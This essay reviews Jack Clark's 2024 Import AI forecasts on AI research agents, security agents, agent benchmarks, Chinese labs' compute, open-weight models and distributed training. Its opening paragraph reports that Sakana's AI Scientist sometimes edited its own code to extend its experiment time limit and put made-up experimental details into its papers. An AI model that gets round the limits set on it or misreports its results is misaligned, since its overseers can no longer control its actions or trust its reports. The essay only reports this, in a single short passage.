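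In issue 383, Clark covered The AI Scientist, a system from the start-up Sakana AI and three academic partners. It proposed machine-learning experiments, ran them and wrote papers for $10 to $15 each. The papers were mediocre and sometimes included made-up experimental details. When an experiment ran past its time limit, the system sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Clark called it a toy example, but predicted that AI would write at least one "genuinely interesting" paper entirely on its own by the summer of 2026.

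In 2025 a paper from the system's successor passed peer review at a conference workshop, though the method it described had not worked. OpenAI wrote in its September 2026 launch post that GPT-6 Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. That is interesting enough for Clark's forecast, but the word "helped" doesn't make clear how much people contributed.

Clark's best evidence that agents could already do useful work came from software security. In *Import AI 390*, Clark (2024) reported that Google's Big Sleep agent had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. The developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Two weeks later, Import AI reported that an agent from the start-up XBOW had found a serious flaw in an open-source question-and-answer site with almost no human help. Both companies had put an existing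 language model inside software that gave it suitable tools. Clark concluded that models were more capable than people thought, and that ordinary use did not bring out what they could do.

These were single successes that the companies had chosen to publish, and neither item includes the agents' failure rate. But *Import AI 424* (Clark, 2025) reported that Big Sleep had since found flaws in other popular programs, including the video tool ffmpeg.

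In *Import AI 393*, Clark covered a sobering result for agents. Researchers at University College London, Anthropic and elsewhere had built BALROG, a benchmark of six games that generate a new world each time, so a model cannot get far by memorising. GPT-4o had the highest average score, 32.34%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 29.98%, but much of both scores came from the two easiest games. On NetHack, a dungeon game in which a win can take hundreds of thousands of steps, the best systems scored between 1% and 2%. Clark called it "a giant brick wall" and speculated that beating it might take a machine as generally intelligent as a person.

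ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests something similar. An agent gets an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Every leading model scored below 1% at launch. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model reached this score in September on the standard setup. With an adapter from OpenAI that kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, the model scored 99.9%. The 37-point gain came from the software around the model, much as Clark had described in 2024.

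Because of that gap, buyers can also learn little from an agent's score without knowing the setup. OpenAI put the higher number in its launch post. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score had risen from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the published post, and that one score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had fallen from 87.8% to 78%, then risen to 83%, within a day. OpenAI replied that it always checks results before publication and that such adjustments are normal.

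### Was 2025 faster than 2024?

Clark did not say how he would measure progress. METR's best-known measure is the length of tasks that a model can complete 50% of the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. By METR's estimates, GPT-4 Turbo managed tasks of about 9 minutes in November 2023, o1 about 39 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 about 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025. The length therefore doubled about every six months in 2024 and about every four months in 2025.

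That supports Clark, but the margin of error is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to test Opus 4.5 properly. Its estimate for the model ranged from under two hours to more than twenty. If the true figure was at the bottom of that range, 2025 was the slower year.

Epoch's capability index also supports Clark's forecast, but only slightly. In December 2025 Epoch found that the best score on the index had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year after that. With three months at the slower rate and nine at the faster one, the score rose by about 13 points in 2024, compared with 15 in 2025. So most of the acceleration had already happened when Clark made his forecast. By this estimate it began before o1 came out, although a fitted line cannot date such a change to the month.

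His explanation was less accurate than his forecast, at least for OpenAI. He had expected bigger base models and more reinforcement learning to combine in 2025, but OpenAI's pretraining was still nearly flat then, so most of its progress probably came from reinforcement learning and test-time compute. The combination came in 2026, when OpenAI credited GPT-6 Astra to "big bets" on both pretraining and reinforcement learning. His explanation fits Anthropic better, because its pretraining had kept improving.

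## Open-weight models, Chinese laboratories and access to computing power

Bigger base models need more chips, and in October 2022 the United States banned exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. Throughout 2024 Clark repeatedly asked who could still train a strong model. By the end of November he had concluded that Chinese companies lacked only computing power. He had also come to believe that training models on separate computers linked over the internet would weaken any policy that relies on monitoring large data centres.

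### Gemma, Llama and the price war

Google released its open-weight Gemma models in February 2024, and Clark saw them as a move in a price war. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 64.3% on MMLU, compared with 45.3% for Meta's Llama 2, and could run on a personal computer. Clark compared the big technology companies to two giants fighting above a crowd, whose punches shower the people below with gold coins. He thought the companies were cutting prices or giving models away to make their rivals' products worth less.

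Meta released the weights of Llama 3's 8- and 70-billion-parameter models in April. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Llama 3*, called them a clear step up in raw performance, though maybe not in efficiency. Clark had no item on that release in issues 370 to 377, and none on Llama 3.1 in issues 379 to 387. He expressed his opinion of Llama 3 mainly in what he wrote about people who used it.

The most telling case is ChipExpert, a model that researchers in Nanjing built to teach students chip design. They took a Llama 3 model and trained it on about 5 billion more tokens from textbooks, papers and circuit code. Meta had already trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 3,000 times as many. Clark found it ironic that China was using a Western model to learn to make the chips the West would not sell it. He wrote that Llama 3 was a substitute for the "raw compute" that China had been denied.

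An open release can partly undo an export control, although companies that use the finished model do not learn how to make the next one. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said it had not copied Llama's design for this reason. Copying was fine for launching products quickly, he said, but DeepSeek wanted to build artificial general intelligence and had to do its own research on model design. Clark took this as an indirect admission of an "open secret" that many other Chinese companies were repackaging Llama.

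Developers also lose control of a model once they release its weights, because anyone can retrain it. In May Clark covered SOPHON, a method that researchers at Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Ant Group developed to prevent this. It simulates someone retraining the model for a forbidden task and adjusts the parameters so that such retraining works poorly, while preserving the model's ordinary performance. It worked on small image models. Clark doubted that it would work on very large ones, and pointed out that it protects only against misuses the developer has thought of. He also noted that Meta and China's censors wanted the same thing, a model that people could download but not use for certain purposes.

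By autumn, Clark thought Meta was trying to make Llama the Linux of AI, the free layer that everyone else builds on. The smallest Llama 3.2 models were meant for phones, and Meta had arranged for them to run on Qualcomm and MediaTek chips at launch. But Clark said the licence was much more onerous than Linux's. It required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission, and it withheld the models that could read images from developers in the European Union.

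Meta did not keep that position for long. Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025, and in July Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. Later that year Alibaba's Qwen models overtook Llama in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Clark had reported an early sign of this shift in November 2024, when one small Qwen model had 26.5 million downloads.

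### How much computing power the Chinese models used

Clark made his case about China over three consecutive issues in November and early December 2024. He began with Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which he thought might be the best open-weight model in the world. It is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, so each token uses only 52 billion of the model's 389 billion parameters.

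Clark concluded that "competency is everywhere, it's just compute that matters". He estimated from a graph in Tencent's paper that the model was trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations), while many Western frontier models used between 10^25 and 10^26. He guessed that the same team might compete with Anthropic and OpenAI if it had as much compute as its Western counterparts.

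His range can be checked with the standard formula C = 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To predict a token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter for each token. Tencent reported training on 7 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 6 × 52 billion × 7 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10^24. Any token count from 3.2 trillion to 32 trillion would have put the model in Clark's range.

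The same formula gives these figures for other models:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Hunyuan-Large | 52 billion | 7 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, largest version | 32 billion | 23.5 trillion | 4.5 × 10^24 |
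| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | about 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 |

The figures support Clark's range but not his conclusion. By his own account, Hunyuan-Large beat the largest Llama 3.1 on MMLU and MATH and lost to it on a couple of harder tests. It used about a seventeenth of the compute. DeepSeek-V2, which Clark had praised in May, narrowly beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on MATH with about a sixth of the compute. The Chinese scores may have been inflated, as Clark suggested Tencent's might be. If they were not, model design was making an enormous difference. Meta had chosen a simpler design that uses every parameter for every token.

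A week after the Tencent item, Clark covered Qwen2.5-Coder, which approached and occasionally exceeded the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on programming tests. He was a little more careful this time, writing that compute was "one of the only things" keeping Chinese teams from the top of the rankings, since they clearly had the talent and the data.

Clark had dropped the qualification by issue 393, in which he covered a translated interview with Liang. Liang said that DeepSeek had never been short of money and that its problem was the embargo on high-end chips. Clark concluded that compute was "the only thing" between Chinese companies and the Western frontier.

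In the same interview, Liang estimated that even the best Chinese developers needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and that getting less out of their data doubled the requirement again. A laboratory with that fourfold handicap would still be behind if it received the same chips as OpenAI. Clark quoted the estimate in full and took it as a sign of how seriously DeepSeek regarded compute, but it describes a gap in know-how.

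### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek soon narrowed that gap with DeepSeek-V3, released on 26 December 2024, three days after the last Import AI of the year. The model matched or beat the largest Llama 3.1 on most published tests and was competitive with GPT-4o, using about an eleventh of Llama's training compute. The ratio in GPU-hours was about the same. DeepSeek reported 2.79 million, and Clark had earlier given Meta's figure for Llama as 30.84 million.

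The two ratios are about the same, so DeepSeek got about as much arithmetic out of each GPU-hour as Meta did. Its saving came from a model that needed less arithmetic. V3 therefore does not support Clark's forecast that Chinese companies would get more out of their chips than Western laboratories did.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. It scored 79.8% on AIME, the olympiad qualifying exam, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, and anyone could download it. On 27 January Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI training, lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Many investors had focused on DeepSeek's estimate that V3 cost $5.6 million to train. That figure covered renting chips for the final training run and left out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of buying the chips.

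Clark had thought a Chinese team would need Western amounts of compute to compete with the leading closed models. Less than two months later, DeepSeek competed with them using about as much compute as Tencent had used, which disproved the strict form of his claim.

People drew opposite conclusions about export controls. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that V3 roughly fit the normal yearly fall in the cost of a given level of ability. American companies were finding similar savings, he wrote, and would spend them on smarter models, so whoever had the most chips would still lead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Both men had a commercial interest in the question, since Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek and Huang's wants to sell to it.

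V3 is a poor test of the export controls because DeepSeek trained it on chips that the US did not ban until October 2023. It used 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules by slowing the links between chips. Chinese companies had also stocked up on earlier chips. In issue 363, Clark noted that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had trained a model on 12,288 GPUs and was building clusters with newer ones. A shortage that begins in late 2023 would mostly affect models trained in 2025 and later.

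The evidence since then favours a weaker version of Clark's claim. In December 2025 DeepSeek's researchers wrote that their V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because they had trained it with less computing power. A month later Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen team, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. He complained that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Both DeepSeek and Lin had reasons to blame a lack of chips, but they were also in a good position to know whether it was holding them back.

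Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. In December 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are still some months behind the best closed ones. That gap is small for companies with far fewer chips, which makes it hard to believe that compute is all that matters. But the gap should have closed if efficiency could fully make up for a shortage of chips. American laboratories can copy the methods in DeepSeek's papers and keep their advantage in chips.

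### Training a model over the internet

Clark also thought companies short of chips could pool what they had. When a developer trains a model in a data centre, thousands of chips work on different pieces of text and combine their adjustments to the model's parameters after every step, so they need extremely fast connections. For a 10-billion-parameter model, the adjustments come to 10 gigabytes even at one byte each, and sending them over a 500-megabit internet link takes 160 seconds.

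The start-up Prime Intellect got around this with DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing the overall change with the others. In a trial that Clark covered in August, machines in Canada, Finland and two American states trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model this way, exchanging results every 500 steps.

For INTELLECT-1, which had 10 billion parameters, Prime Intellect's contributors synchronised every 100 steps and rounded the numbers they sent to eight bits. The company measured efficiency as model FLOP utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical maximum computing power used to train the model. Utilisation was 43% without communication between sites, 41.4% across the United States, 37.1% across the Atlantic and 36.2% around the world. A global run therefore needed about a fifth more GPU time than one without that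 communication.

That is a modest price, but the model was weak. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, while Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from the previous year scored 45.3%. Clark acknowledged that it did "well but not amazingly". Prime Intellect pointed out that the leading models had been trained on more than ten times as much text.

DeMo, which Clark covered in the last issue of the year, reduces the traffic in a different way. Many training methods keep a running average of recent adjustments, called momentum, to smooth out noise. Normally every machine has the same momentum because they all share their full adjustments at each step, but with DeMo each machine keeps its own. After every step it picks out the fast-changing components, sends those to the others and subtracts them from its local total. The slower components build up there until they are large enough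 to send.

Import AI reported that, for a 1-billion-parameter model, each machine sent 110.32 megabytes per step instead of 2,416.6, or 22 times less, and training went about as well. On a 500-megabit link, sending the data takes under two seconds instead of 39. Clark said nobody knew whether the method would work for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. If the traffic grew in proportion to the number of parameters, sending the data for a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1 would take about twelve minutes per step on that link.

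### What this does to AI policy

Clark had already connected distributed training with "breaking AI policy" in the spring, when *Import AI 367* covered a Google method for training across distant sites. Over the following months he developed the argument that governments can track customers who rent 5,000 GPUs, but not everyone who rents 100. If a hundred small customers can train one model together, rules that require cloud companies to identify their biggest clients won't cover them. Companies under export controls could pool their older chips in the same way.

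This suited Clark's growing scepticism about controlling AI. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) looked back at OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2, a language model he had helped to make. He suspected that withholding it had mainly encouraged others to build copies. He put the cost of training such a model at up to $100,000 in 2019 and no more than $500 five years later, and wrote that nobody can control a technology whose price falls that fast. He opposed licences for AI developers but still wanted governments to monitor what AI systems can do. Distributed training does not prevent such monitoring of public models, though it could hide models that their makers keep private.

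The obvious objection is that INTELLECT-1 was small. The largest Llama 3.1 model used about 600 times as much compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, about 1,700 times INTELLECT-1's total. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk.

Memory is another obstacle for small contributors, because DiLoCo requires every site to hold a complete copy of the model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a copy of the largest Llama 3.1 would fill roughly 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips, not counting the memory needed to process text. Clark's customer with 100 GPUs could just about take part, but a hobbyist could not.

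Large companies also use distributed training. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025, across several data centres, and DiLoCo itself came from Google. Clark had hoped that distributed training would let "federations of people" counterbalance these companies, but it also helps them build models too large for any single site. So far, efficiency has been a quicker way to get around a compute threshold than pooling chips. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, without using anyone else's chips.

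### The guess about April 2025

In issue 393 Clark guessed that someone would train a 30-billion-parameter model in a distributed run by April 2025. He was right about the date and the size, since Prime Intellect started training the 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 in the middle of that month and released it in May.

But INTELLECT-2 was a reinforcement learning run by an American start-up on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained. This kind of training is much easier to distribute because the computers taking part do not have to exchange adjustments with each other. Contributors around the world downloaded the current model, generated answers to mathematics and programming problems, and sent back the text, which a central group of machines used to train the model. The finished model was only slightly better than QwQ-32B at mathematics and programming.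 Nine months earlier, in August 2024, Clark had described Chinese researchers building on an American model, also to get around a shortage of chips.

If he meant pretraining, as the comparison with INTELLECT-1 suggests, he was a few weeks too early. Nous Research, the start-up behind DeMo, began pretraining a 40-billion-parameter model over the internet in May 2025. In 2026 contributors to a network called Templar finished Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model pretrained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its pretraining took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND formula, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but less than a seventieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 two years earlier.

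Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest distributed training runs were about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs. They were growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates held, distributed training would catch up in about five years.
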